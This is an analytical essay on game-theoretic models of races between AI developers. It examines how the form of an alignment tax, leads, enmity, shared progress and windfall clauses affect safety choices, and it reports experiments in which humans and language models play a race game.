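The proportional tax leads to less safety than the additive tax because precautions shrink the gap between the developers' scores. With capabilities of 1.25 and 1, the gap is 0.25 if neither developer takes precautions. If both choose a safety of 1/3, an additive tax leaves the gap at 0.25, but a proportional tax reduces it to 0.17, so the laggard has to give up less safety to overtake.

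Under a proportional tax with τ = 1, full safety would reduce the leader's score to 0, and any slightly less careful laggard would beat it. So no lead makes the leader fully safe. With a lower rate, a finite lead is enough. At τ = 0.25 and e = 0.5, the leader is fully safe once it is about 17% stronger than the laggard.

Part of the difference comes from the exact formula for the proportional tax. If safety multiplied the score by exp(−τs) instead, the leader's safety would be ln ρ/(τe), which is the additive formula applied to the logarithm of capability. For capabilities of 1.25 and 1, this gives 0.45 rather than 0.33. A larger lead makes the leader safer under all three formulas.

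### When luck plays a part

The effect of a larger lead on the leader's safety can change direction if the weaker developer sometimes wins. For example, in a difference contest with m = 4, e = 1 and τ = 1, two developers start with capability 1, and then one rises to 1.5.

At e = 1, the condition for the best choice becomes relative win loss = 1/s. Under an additive tax, the leader's relative win loss is 4(1 − P), where P is now the leader's probability of winning. The laggard wins with probability 1 − P, so its relative win loss is 4P. Their best choices are therefore

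s₁ = 1/(4(1 − P)) and s₂ = 1/(4P).

When the developers are equal, P is 1/2, both choose a safety of 0.5 and the disaster risk is 50%.

To find P when they are unequal, let L be the logarithm of the leader's odds. Then 1/(1 − P) equals 1 + exp(L), and 1/P equals 1 + exp(−L). In a difference contest, L is also m times the gap between the scores, so

L = m(x₁ − x₂) − m(s₁ − s₂).

The best choices imply that m(s₁ − s₂) is exp(L) − exp(−L), which is the definition of 2 sinh L. This gives one equation with one unknown:

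L + 2 sinh L = m(x₁ − x₂).

With a lead of 0.5, the right-hand side is 2 and the solution is L ≈ 0.637. The leader has a safety of 0.72 and wins 65% of the time, while the laggard has a safety of 0.38 and wins 35% of the time. The disaster risk is 0.65 × 0.28 + 0.35 × 0.62, or about 39%, compared with 50% when neither has a lead.

Under a proportional tax, the relative win losses are 4x₁(1 − P) and 4x₂P. Each developer's best safety level is the same expression as before, divided by its own capability. The tax reduces the score by safety times capability, so capability cancels and each developer loses exactly as much score as under the additive tax. The equation for L is therefore unchanged, and the leader still wins 65% of the time.

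The leader gives up 0.72 of its score under both taxes, but it gets less safety in return under the proportional tax. The additive tax takes one unit of score per unit of safety, so the leader's safety is 0.72. The proportional tax takes 1.5 units from a developer with capability 1.5, so the leader's safety is only 0.48. The laggard's safety is still 0.38, and the disaster risk rises to 55%.

The lead lowers 1 − P in the criterion from 0.50 to 0.35. Under the additive tax, this reduces the leader's relative win loss from 2 to 1.38, so the leader becomes safer. Under the proportional tax, the 50% increase in capability slightly outweighs the fall in 1 − P, so the relative win loss rises from 2 to 2.08.

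The reversal doesn't last for every size of lead. This table keeps the laggard at capability 1.

| Leader's capability | Leader's safety, additive | Disaster risk, additive | Leader's safety, proportional | Disaster risk, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 47% | 0.48 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 39% | 0.48 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 15% | 0.52 | 53% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.61 | 43% |

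Under the proportional tax, the risk is close to its highest when the leader is 1.5 times as strong as the laggard. It falls back to 50% when the leader is about 2.3 times as strong, and keeps falling as the lead grows, because the leader becomes so likely to win that the tax hardly matters.

The reversal also depends on how decisive the race is, which m measures. For two developers close to capability 1, a small lead lowers the leader's safety under the proportional tax only if m is below 6. Above 6, the leader becomes safer, but the disaster risk still rises a little at first because the laggard's safety falls by more than the leader's rises. When the race is very decisive, the risk starts to fall at a smaller lead. At m = 20, raising the leader's capability from 1 to 1.5 cuts the risk from 90% to 73%. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its value in a race that the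 highest score always wins.

Lower enmity weakens the reversal too. At e = 0.5 and m = 8, two equal developers again face a risk of 50%. A lead raises the risk to at most about 52%, and the risk returns to 50% once the leader is 1.4 times as strong as its rival. So the proportional tax in a difference contest produces a limited exception to the rule that a lead makes the race safer. The exception requires a fairly noisy race and a moderate lead, and it is largest when enmity is high.

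The exception disappears in a ratio contest. With m = 2, e = 1 and τ = 1, equal developers with capability 1 choose a safety of 0.5. If the leader's capability rises to 1.5, it wins 60% of the time under either tax, and the laggard's safety is 0.45. The leader's safety rises to 0.83 under the additive tax, which lowers the disaster risk from 50% to 32%. Under the proportional tax, its safety rises only to 0.56 and the risk falls to 48%. The proportional tax has a smaller effect because the leader's capability cancels out of its relative loss in win probability, leaving only the factor 1 − P, which shrinks as the lead grows. Even a leader three times as strong as the laggard lowers the risk only to 41% under this tax.

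Here too, the effect of the tax depends on the scale used for capability. The proportional tax makes a larger lead harmful only if the outcome of the race depends on the gap in capability. If it depends on the ratio, extra capability increases the score lost to each precaution but reduces the value of each unit of score in the same proportion. These effects cancel, leaving only the effect of the leader's greater chance of winning.

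### A tax on the probability of winning

Under a multiplicative tax, the answer is different for each rule about who receives the lost probability. Suppose e = 1, τ = 1, and the developers would be equally likely to win without precautions. Then one pulls ahead, so that without precautions it would win 80% of the time. The table shows what the leader and the laggard choose.

| Who receives the lost probability | Both, at 50:50 | Leader, at 80:20 | Laggard, at 80:20 |
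|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 1.00 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both, by rescaling | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

If the rival receives the lost win probability, the leader's precautions transfer its large chance of winning to the laggard. The leader's relative win loss is Q/P, where Q is its probability of winning before either tax and P is its probability after both. At 50:50, both developers are fully safe and each wins half the time, so the relative win loss is 0.5/0.5 = 1. At 80:20, full safety by both would swap their chances of winning, and the leader's relative win loss would be 0.8/0.2 = 4. The leader therefore cuts its safety until the loss is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which equals 1/s at a safety level of s = 0.625. The laggard has little probability to lose and remains fully safe. The disaster risk rises from 0 at 50:50 to 19% at 80:20.

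That swap is a reason to doubt this version, because it is hard to imagine a precaution that gives a weak developer the strong one's chances when both take it in full. The result also depends on a heavy tax. When τ is below about 0.57, a leader with 80:20 odds is fully safe, as it was at 50:50.

If the probability of winning that the leader loses to the tax goes to nobody, the lead has no effect on the leader's best safety level. That level is 1/(2τ) + v/2, where v is the value of a race nobody wins, and it doesn't depend on either developer's odds. The table assumes that a race nobody wins is as bad as a disaster, so v = 0.

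With rescaling, the leader's relative win loss is (1 − P)τ/(1 − τs), and a lead lowers it, as in the ratio contest. The leader wins about 70% of the time rather than 80%, because it takes more precautions than the laggard. The disaster risk falls from 33% to 29%. So under a multiplicative tax, a larger lead can make the leader less safe, leave its safety unchanged or make it safer, and the sizes of the tax and the lead don't determine which.

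### A laggard that can still win

When the highest score always wins, only the leader's safety matters. If luck also affects the outcome, the laggard's safety matters too, and in all four combinations of tax and contest above, the laggard becomes less careful as it falls further behind. If the laggard wins often enough, its reduced care could outweigh the leader's extra care.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* combines an additive tax with a difference contest, where a lead lowers the overall risk in the examples above. This fits the paper's finding, stated in its abstract, that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability. But Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reach a more mixed conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states racing to use a technology that could harm both.

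In this model, each state's technical knowledge grows randomly over time, so the state that is behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait, use a more capable version of the technology, or use a less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster depends on the difference between a state's knowledge and the capability of the version it uses. Holding back one step therefore lowers that chance by the same amount at any level of knowledge short of full mastery, which is close to an additive tax.

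Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that whether a lead reduces risk depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners on safety while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

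A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose a laggard can make one attempt that wins with probability 30% and causes a disaster with probability 10%. Otherwise the leader wins safely. Under the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, the laggard gets 1 − e by doing nothing and an expected 0.3 + 0.6(1 − e) by making the attempt, so the attempt is better if e is above 0.25. If the laggard catches up with the leader, it understands the technology better, so the same 30% chance of winning might come with only a 2% chance of disaster. The attempt is then worthwhile if e is above about 0.06.

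At e = 0.5, the laggard makes the attempt whether it is behind or has caught up, and catching up cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. At e = 0.2, it makes the attempt only after catching up, so catching up raises the risk from 0 to 2%. If the laggard's attempt won only 3% of the time, with the same 10% chance of disaster, it would try only if enmity exceeded about 0.77. The full model is more complicated, partly because the leader may hurry to win before a desperate laggard makes a risky attempt, but the laggard's reasoning is similar. The paper's other main finding, that a safer technology can raise the risk, concerns what a team gives up for safety rather than the size of the lead.

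This result differs from the additive examples above because the models treat catching up differently, not because of the form of the tax. In the difference contest, a laggard that catches up uses its new strength to compete with the leader, and two equal developers take the same risks at every level of capability. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up can match its earlier performance at lower risk, and may settle for that. Its probability of success also depends mainly on the version it uses, not on its gap with the leader.

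In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, only the more capable firm's distance above the safety threshold creates risk, so a firm that is behind adds none until it catches up. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the lagging firm always develops at full speed. The leader develops up to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up.

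In this model, the leader can be the cautious firm because a disaster would end its own profits and there is no finish line that the laggard could reach first with a lucky attempt. Pacing is an equilibrium only if the danger is great enough, and when the danger is low both firms race. But the prospect of gaining a lead also tempts firms to abandon a shared pause. The temptation is stronger if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

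A lead can fail to make the race safer in two ways. The leader may not become safer, which depends on the tax and the contest. Or the leader may become safer while the laggard becomes reckless, which depends on whether the laggard can still win and how much it hates losing.

### Experiments on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests the second part with people by turning the race of Han and colleagues into an online game. Pairs of participants play rival companies and choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earns 1.4 more per round, whatever the opponent does.

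The game lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The company furthest ahead at the end gets a prize of 100, which the two split if they tie. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that company chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

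The data supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices. A group with a maximum of 10%, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two. The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, as the paper acknowledges.

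The opponent's last move mattered most. In a regression that also included position and the participant's own last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Position had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the most detailed regression, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without a control for the participant's first move (p = 0.11).

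After other rounds, however, leaders seem to have been less careful. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the regression's coefficients add up to a rise of about 19% in the odds of choosing Unsafe with each step ahead. If both had chosen Unsafe, the rise is about 23%. The paper doesn't test these sums, so they may be noise. But in a simpler regression with a single effect of position for all situations, participants who were further ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the estimate is uncertain. The claim that leaders were more careful is therefore supported only for pairs that had been playing Safe, and not very strongly even there.

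Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by making Unsafe moves. The researchers warn that their estimates are associations, since each choice depends on everything before it.

The payoffs give leaders a reason to be careful that is unrelated to the speed they lose. A player who ends up behind never faces a setback, so a player who is sure to lose gains 1.4 from every Unsafe round at no risk, while a player who is sure to win risks the prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, one more Unsafe round raises the chance of losing everything by ten percentage points, which reduces the expected prize by about 10 for a gain of 1.4. The leader should therefore be more careful than the laggard even if Unsafe development were no faster than Safe development. In the models above, by contrast, the laggard's AI can cause a disaster only if the laggard wins, and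 the disaster then harms both sides.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. They compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 of the human participants over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano (a small OpenAI model), 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The opponent's last move best predicted a human's choice, while the gap in progress best predicted GPT-5-nano's.

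They also ran races with three to five players, in which some prompts described the company's executive as either more willing or less willing to take risks. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in these races.

| Executive's attitude to risk in the prompt | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Low | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Medium | 41% | 38% | 33% |
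| High | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description of an executive's character, or with a cautious one, the model took more risks when it was behind, as the human study would suggest. A bolder description, one sentence long, reversed this, and the model took more risks when it was ahead. The table counts every company tied for first place as a leader, including all of them in the opening round, so its figures only roughly measure the effect of a lead.

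There is also reason to doubt that language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. It is a small model, and the larger ones may do better. The researchers treat all their findings as exploratory.

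Neither experiment can show which form the tax takes because, as in the game of Han and colleagues, every player moves at the same two speeds, so Safe development is both a deduction of half a step and a cut of one third. The leader is further along the track but isn't a stronger developer, and precautions slow it no more than they slow the laggard. A test would need players of unequal strength. If Unsafe development moved one company three steps and the other one and a half, Safe development would move them two and a half steps and one step under an additive tax, but two steps and one step under a proportional tax. The experimenters could then see whether the stronger company takes fewer precautions under the proportional tax, which slows it more.

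## Does more enmity always raise the risk?

In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so it falls as enmity rises. This conclusion is sturdier than the one about leads. In the condition for a developer's best choice of safety,

relative win loss = 1 / (s_i − (1 − e)s_j),

the tax affects only the left-hand side and enmity appears only on the right. If e rises, a rival's win becomes worse for the developer, so the right-hand side falls and the developer accepts a smaller loss in its chance of winning. The relative win loss rises with a developer's own safety under every form of the tax, so a developer that wants a smaller loss has to choose less safety. In one case, a multiplicative tax whose lost probability goes to nobody, the right-hand side doesn't contain enmity at all.

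The rival's reaction makes the fall larger. If the rival becomes less careful, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, so its victory is worth less to the developer. The rival's score also rises, so the developer is less likely to win, and extra safety reduces that chance by a larger proportion. Both effects lead the developer to cut its own safety.

For example, two equal developers in a difference contest with m = 4, an additive tax of 1 and enmity of 1 both choose a safety of 0.50. If their enmity halves and one developer stays at 0.50, the other raises its safety only to 0.64. But the best reply to 0.64 is 0.74, the best reply to 0.74 is 0.81, and so on until both reach full safety. More than two thirds of the improvement comes from the developers' responses to each other.

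In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people also tended to copy their opponent's last move. The researchers could reproduce the main patterns with a small set of strategies that depend on what the opponent does. But players met the same opponent repeatedly, so some of them may have been retaliating rather than recalculating their odds.

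### The general reason

Economists call results of this kind monotone comparative statics. Milgrom and Shannon's *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for someone's best choices to move in only one direction as a parameter changes. A central part of this condition is single crossing, which means that the advantage of one option over another can change sign at most once as the parameter rises.

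To check this for enmity, it helps to rewrite a developer's expected payoff as

average safety − e × (probability that the rival wins) × (rival's safety),

where average safety is the probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster. Now compare a safer choice with a less safe one. The safer choice makes the rival more likely to win, so an increase in e lowers its payoff by more. Its advantage shrinks steadily, and once it has gone it never returns.

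This argument requires no formula for the tax, only that precautions give some probability of winning to a rival whose AI might be safe. It also applies when the highest score always wins, or when a developer can choose between only two levels of safety. *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that even weaker conditions are enough to compare just two cases, such as the same firm under two regimes. Comparing a race before and after a treaty would be another example.

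Paul Milgrom and John Roberts extended this kind of reasoning from single choices to equilibria in 1994. A race can have several equilibria, but if each developer's safety rises with its rival's, more enmity can only lower safety in the safest and least safe equilibria or leave it unchanged. Developers might still switch between equilibria for reasons other than higher enmity.

Small cuts in safety by both developers, starting from their best choices, raise the disaster risk. This isn't obvious, because a cut by the more careful developer also makes it more likely to win, which might reduce the risk overall. The rewritten payoff shows why the risk still rises. At a developer's best choice, a small cut in safety leaves its payoff unchanged. The cut makes the rival less likely to win, so the amount subtracted for losing falls, and average safety must fall by just as much. The disaster risk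 is 1 minus average safety, so it rises. This follows from the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, though they don't state it.

### How much enmity matters

The forms of the tax and the contest affect how much a given change in enmity raises or lowers safety. The table shows what two equal developers with capability 1 choose when m = 4 and τ = 1.

| Tax and contest | Safety at e = 1 | Safety at e = 0.5 |
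|---|---|---|
| Additive or proportional, difference contest | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Additive or proportional, ratio contest | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Multiplicative, rescaled | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Multiplicative, rival receives the lost probability | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative, nobody receives it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The additive and proportional taxes share a row because both reduce the score to 1 − s when capability is 1. The gap between the first two rows therefore comes from the contest. In the difference contest, the relative win loss is 2 at every shared level of safety. The developers' safety is 1/(2e), where e is enmity, so halving enmity doubles safety and cuts the disaster risk from 50% to zero.

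In the ratio contest, each additional precaution removes a larger share of the remaining score. The relative win loss is 3 at a safety of 0.33 and 4 at 0.50, and it grows without limit as safety approaches 1. Safety is 1/(1 + 2e), so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the disaster risk from 67% to 50%, and full safety requires zero enmity. The same reduction in enmity might therefore solve the problem in one model and barely help in another.

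Developers can also differ in enmity. In the difference contest above, suppose one developer has enmity 1 and the other 0.5. The more hostile developer chooses a safety of about 0.63 and the less hostile one about 0.73, and the disaster risk is about 33%. If both had enmity 0.5, both would be fully safe, so the more hostile developer makes its rival much less careful. But the less hostile developer also makes its rival more careful, since two developers with enmity 1 would each choose a safety of 0.50.

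### Where enmity has no effect

If a multiplicative tax lowers a developer's chance of winning without raising anyone else's, enmity has no effect. Each developer would still prefer to win, but it can't reduce its rival's chance by being reckless.

Enmity also has no effect while the developers stay at full safety. This happens in the table when the rival receives the lost probability, and in the difference contest at any enmity below 0.5. By contrast, if the highest score always wins and two teams are exactly equal, Δ/e is 0 for any positive e, so reducing the hostility between them would have no effect unless it removed the hostility entirely.

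A developer with enmity above 1 prefers a disaster to a rival's safe victory, so a more careful rival is worse for it. It might respond to a rival's caution by becoming less careful itself. The argument about the safest and least safe equilibria would then no longer work, although the direct effect of enmity is still to make the developer less careful.

With three or more developers, one developer's caution also need not make the others more cautious. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan models laboratories that choose how much of their computation to use for research, and whose research endangers everyone whether or not they win. Extra speed improves a laboratory's odds most when it has an even chance of winning. If one of three equal laboratories slows down, the other two's chances rise from one-third towards one-half, so speed becomes more valuable to them.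 They also have more to lose from a catastrophe, because they are more likely to win the prize. Near equal speeds, this second effect outweighs the first only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each of the N laboratories keeps regardless of who wins. Any prize is enough for two laboratories, but it must be worth more than 3 times that amount for three and more than 8 times for four.

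More valuable prizes still make Gan's laboratories race faster. A laboratory delays another month only if doing so reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. In Gan's illustrative calibration with three laboratories, the required reduction is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. That part is proportional to the prize's share of the laboratories' total potential gain, which is 50%. Halving that share would lower the required reduction to 4.5%, and in the calibration a lower required reduction means slower research.

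### States that can wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a demanding test of the result, because most of the parameters in their model can raise or lower the risk depending on the others. But whenever a change in enmity affects the risk, more enmity raises it. They show this for the safest equilibrium when a race has several. Their payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, which are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs minus 1.

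Suppose two equally advanced states can both wait until one of them masters the technology and can use it without risk. Each then has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. One state could instead keep trying a weaker version that it understands fairly well. If each attempt has an 11.5% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens, repeated attempts end in disaster with probability 1/12.5, or 8%. Trying is better than waiting only if e/2 exceeds 0.08, meaning e exceeds 0.16. Below that level both states wait, so the risk stays at zero even as enmity rises toward it.

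Here the states take risks to keep the rival from winning, and the prospect of disaster only restrains them. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also examine a version where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and their main findings still hold. They note that the harm the winner does to the loser can be enough to make both sides take risks that leave them worse off. They suggest that reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may work better than trying to widen or narrow the gap between great powers.

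### Racing or pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint, Edward Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A winner that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses has none. Pausing lowers a state's score by 0.15, and each state's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores, so the tax is additive. A state gets 1 if it wins without a catastrophe, 1 − W if it loses without one, and −C if there is a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage.

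Roussel and colleagues present C as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, since it allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. But W and C affect the states' choices only through a single ratio. If the payoffs are rescaled so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W/(1 + C). Enmity is therefore

e = W/(1 + C).

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the largest possible winner's advantage amounts to an enmity of 1/3. A greater fear of disaster has exactly the same effect as lower enmity toward the rival.

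The paper's formulas then give a level of enmity below which each state pauses. The table uses the paper's setting for well-informed states, a decisiveness of 10, and compares a race between equal states with a race where one state has a lead of 0.2.

| A state pauses | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | e below 0.39 | Always | e below 0.22 |
| Even if its rival races | e below 0.10 | e below 0.43 | e below 0.06 |

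When the states are equal, the only equilibrium is for both to pause if enmity is below 0.10, and for both to race if it is above 0.39. Between those values, either can happen, depending on whether the states trust each other. As enmity rises, a racing equilibrium appears and then the pausing one disappears, so neither the safest nor the least safe equilibrium ever becomes safer. When one state leads and enmity is between 0.22 and 0.43, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

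They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, government summits and polls, including one in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. In their model this would help, but C is measured relative to the value of winning, so it might not rise if governments come to believe both that superintelligence is more dangerous and that controlling it is more valuable. Public fear also can't change governments' choices unless it affects what they want.

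### When the size of the disaster drops out

In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a greater disaster doesn't make either player more careful. The model has two players who decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. If the AI is safe, which happens with probability π, the first to deploy receives most of the value V and the other player receives a share S. If the AI is unsafe, both lose D.

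Suppose I = 10, π = 0.5, D = 100 and S = 0. A player that deploys first expects a payoff of 0.5V − 50 − 10. If its rival deploys first, it expects −50. The expected loss from disaster is 50 either way, so deploying first is better whenever V is above 20. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", where each player deploys at an expected loss because it expects its rival to deploy otherwise. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 220 while the lower limit stays at 20, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring either player.

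This seems to contradict the moratorium model, where a worse catastrophe reduces effective enmity and encourages a pause. The results differ because Tan compares deploying now with letting an equally unsafe rival deploy now. A player can't give up some of its chance of winning in return for a safer outcome, so only the prospect of the rival winning affects the decision.

The cancellation is exact only if a player can go first by deploying an instant earlier than its rival. Suppose instead that it has to deploy a month earlier, and that another month of safety research would raise π from 0.50 to 0.55. Going first then adds five percentage points of disaster risk, and the value at which going first becomes worthwhile is 20 + 0.1D, which is 30 if D is 100 and 120 if D is 1,000. So even a short delay between the players' decisions lets the disaster deter them again, though it has to be very large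 to have much effect.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches the opposite conclusion from Tan's for a similar reason. In both models, a disaster harms both players, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, a higher hazard makes pacing more likely because a firm can reduce the danger by holding back.

Tan's players do respond to the disaster if they think their rival is more careless. If one player believes that its own AI would be safe with probability 0.50 but its rival's with probability 0.45, the value at which it deploys falls from 20 to 10. The larger D is, the earlier it deploys, because it believes it is preventing a worse outcome. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues has a milder version of this effect, in which a developer cuts its own safety if its rival's falls. Tan's version could be worse because the beliefs need not be true, and each player might think the other is more careless.

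### Sharing the prize

If the prospect of a rival winning makes developers reckless, one remedy is to make losing less bad for them. In Tan's model, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the deployment value from 20 to 40, and with an equal split no player has a reason to go first. The division of the prize directly changes the decision, unlike the size of the disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add prize sharing to the race of Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Let g be the share they pledge and h their "donation enmity", which is how bad they consider donating the profits to be compared with a disaster. Winning safely is then worth 1 − gh instead of 1. The developers behave as if their enmity were

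e(1 − g)/(1 − gh).

The pledged share goes to the same causes whoever wins, so the developers compete only for the rest. This formula comes from the payoffs alone, so it holds for every form of the tax.

For example, with enmity of 0.5, a pledge of half the prize and donation enmity of 0.5, effective enmity falls to 1/3. The leader's safety then rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if the highest score always wins, the tax is additive and the lead is 0.25. The leader keeps less of the prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so it would want to join.

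Bova and colleagues find that developers often want to join the clause, and that they gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. With µ = 2 and e = 0.5, two teams that do not yet know who is ahead find it attractive to promise to donate everything if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every developer signs, and they acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

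Whether the leader wants to join depends on the tax, though. Under a proportional tax of 1 with capabilities of 1.25 and 1, the same pledge raises the leader's safety only from 0.33 to 0.43, and its payoff falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32, so it would refuse. A pledge of 80% would raise its safety to 0.60 and its payoff to 0.36. The clause reduces the risk under both taxes, but under the proportional tax a modest pledge doesn't raise the leader's safety enough to make up for what it gives away.

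## What happens when every developer becomes more capable?

Most progress in AI is shared, because better chips, published methods and larger budgets raise every developer's capability at about the same time. Whether this changes the race depends on the form of the tax and on what it means for two developers to improve equally.

Suppose the highest score always wins, enmity e is 0.5, the tax rate is 1, and capability is 1.25 for the leader and 1 for the laggard. The leader's safety is then 0.50 under the additive tax and 0.33 under the proportional tax. Doubling both capabilities raises the leader's safety to 1.00 under the additive tax and leaves it at 0.33 under the proportional tax. Adding 1 to both capabilities instead leaves the leader's safety at 0.50 under the additive tax and lowers it to 0.20 under the proportional tax.

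The additive formula, Δ/(τe), depends only on the gap between the developers' capabilities. Doubling both capabilities widens the gap, while adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. The proportional formula depends only on their ratio, ρ. Doubling both capabilities doesn't change the ratio, but adding 1 to capabilities of 1.25 and 1 cuts it from 1.25 to 1.125. General progress can therefore make this race safer, more dangerous or neither, depending on the form of the tax and on whether progress multiplies both capabilities or adds the same amount to each.

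### Equal developers in a noisy race

If luck also affects who wins, progress can change safety even when there is no lead. Consider two developers with the same capability x, who choose the same safety s and each win half the time. Each developer's best choice is then the safety at which its relative win loss equals 1/(es). Under an additive tax in a ratio contest, the relative win loss is half of mτ/(x − τs), so

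mτ / (2(x − τs)) = 1/(es), which gives s = 2x / (τ(me + 2)).

The other three combinations of tax and contest work the same way. The table lists each formula, which applies up to a maximum safety of 1, and its value for m = 4, e = 1 and τ = 1.

| Tax and contest | Safety | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 2/(mτe) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proportional, ratio | 2/(τ(me + 2)) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
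| Additive, ratio | 2x/(τ(me + 2)) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Proportional, difference | 2/(mτxe) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

When every developer becomes more capable, their safety doesn't change if the tax is additive in a difference contest or proportional in a ratio contest. An additive tax in a ratio contest takes a fixed amount from a growing score, so each precaution takes away a smaller share of the score and the developers become safer. A proportional tax in a difference contest takes more points from a stronger developer for the same precaution, and each point matters as much as before, so the developers become less safe. In that case, doubling everyone's capability has the same effect as doubling the decisiveness m.

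Under a multiplicative tax, capability matters only through the odds the developers would have without precautions. Equally capable developers always have even odds, so progress that keeps them equal changes nothing. If one developer is ahead, the effect of progress depends on the type of contest. With capabilities of 4 and 2, m = 1 and no precautions, the leader wins a difference contest 88% of the time, and doubling both capabilities raises this to 98%. In a ratio contest, the leader wins 67% of the time both before and after the doubling.

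When developers have unequal capabilities, the effect of progress on disaster risk depends on how it changes both the alignment tax and the lead. The next table gives the disaster risk for a leader with capability 1.5 and a laggard with capability 1, again with e = 1 and τ = 1. The decisiveness is 4 in the difference contests and 2 in the ratio contests.

| Tax and contest | 1.5 and 1 | Both doubled | Both plus 1 |
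|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| Proportional, ratio | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| Additive, ratio | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Proportional, difference | 55% | 70% | 74% |

In the bottom two rows, the risk moves the same way whether progress doubles capabilities or adds to them. In the top two rows, where tax and contest match, the kind of progress matters. Adding the same amount to both developers' capabilities leaves the risk under the additive tax at 39%, but doubling both cuts it to 15% because it widens the gap between them.

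### What µ measures

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the risk falls as µ, the highest capability a team can have, grows. They reason that a team is less inclined to cut corners if doing so gains it little.

This result depends on the additive tax. Dividing every score by µ doesn't change which is highest, and it turns x − τs into x/µ − (τ/µ)s. Raising µ tenfold is therefore the same as keeping capabilities as they were and cutting the tax rate to a tenth. Under a proportional tax, the score is x(1 − τs), so µ multiplies every team's score equally and never changes their order. This holds whatever we assume the teams know, because the argument depends only on the order of the scores.

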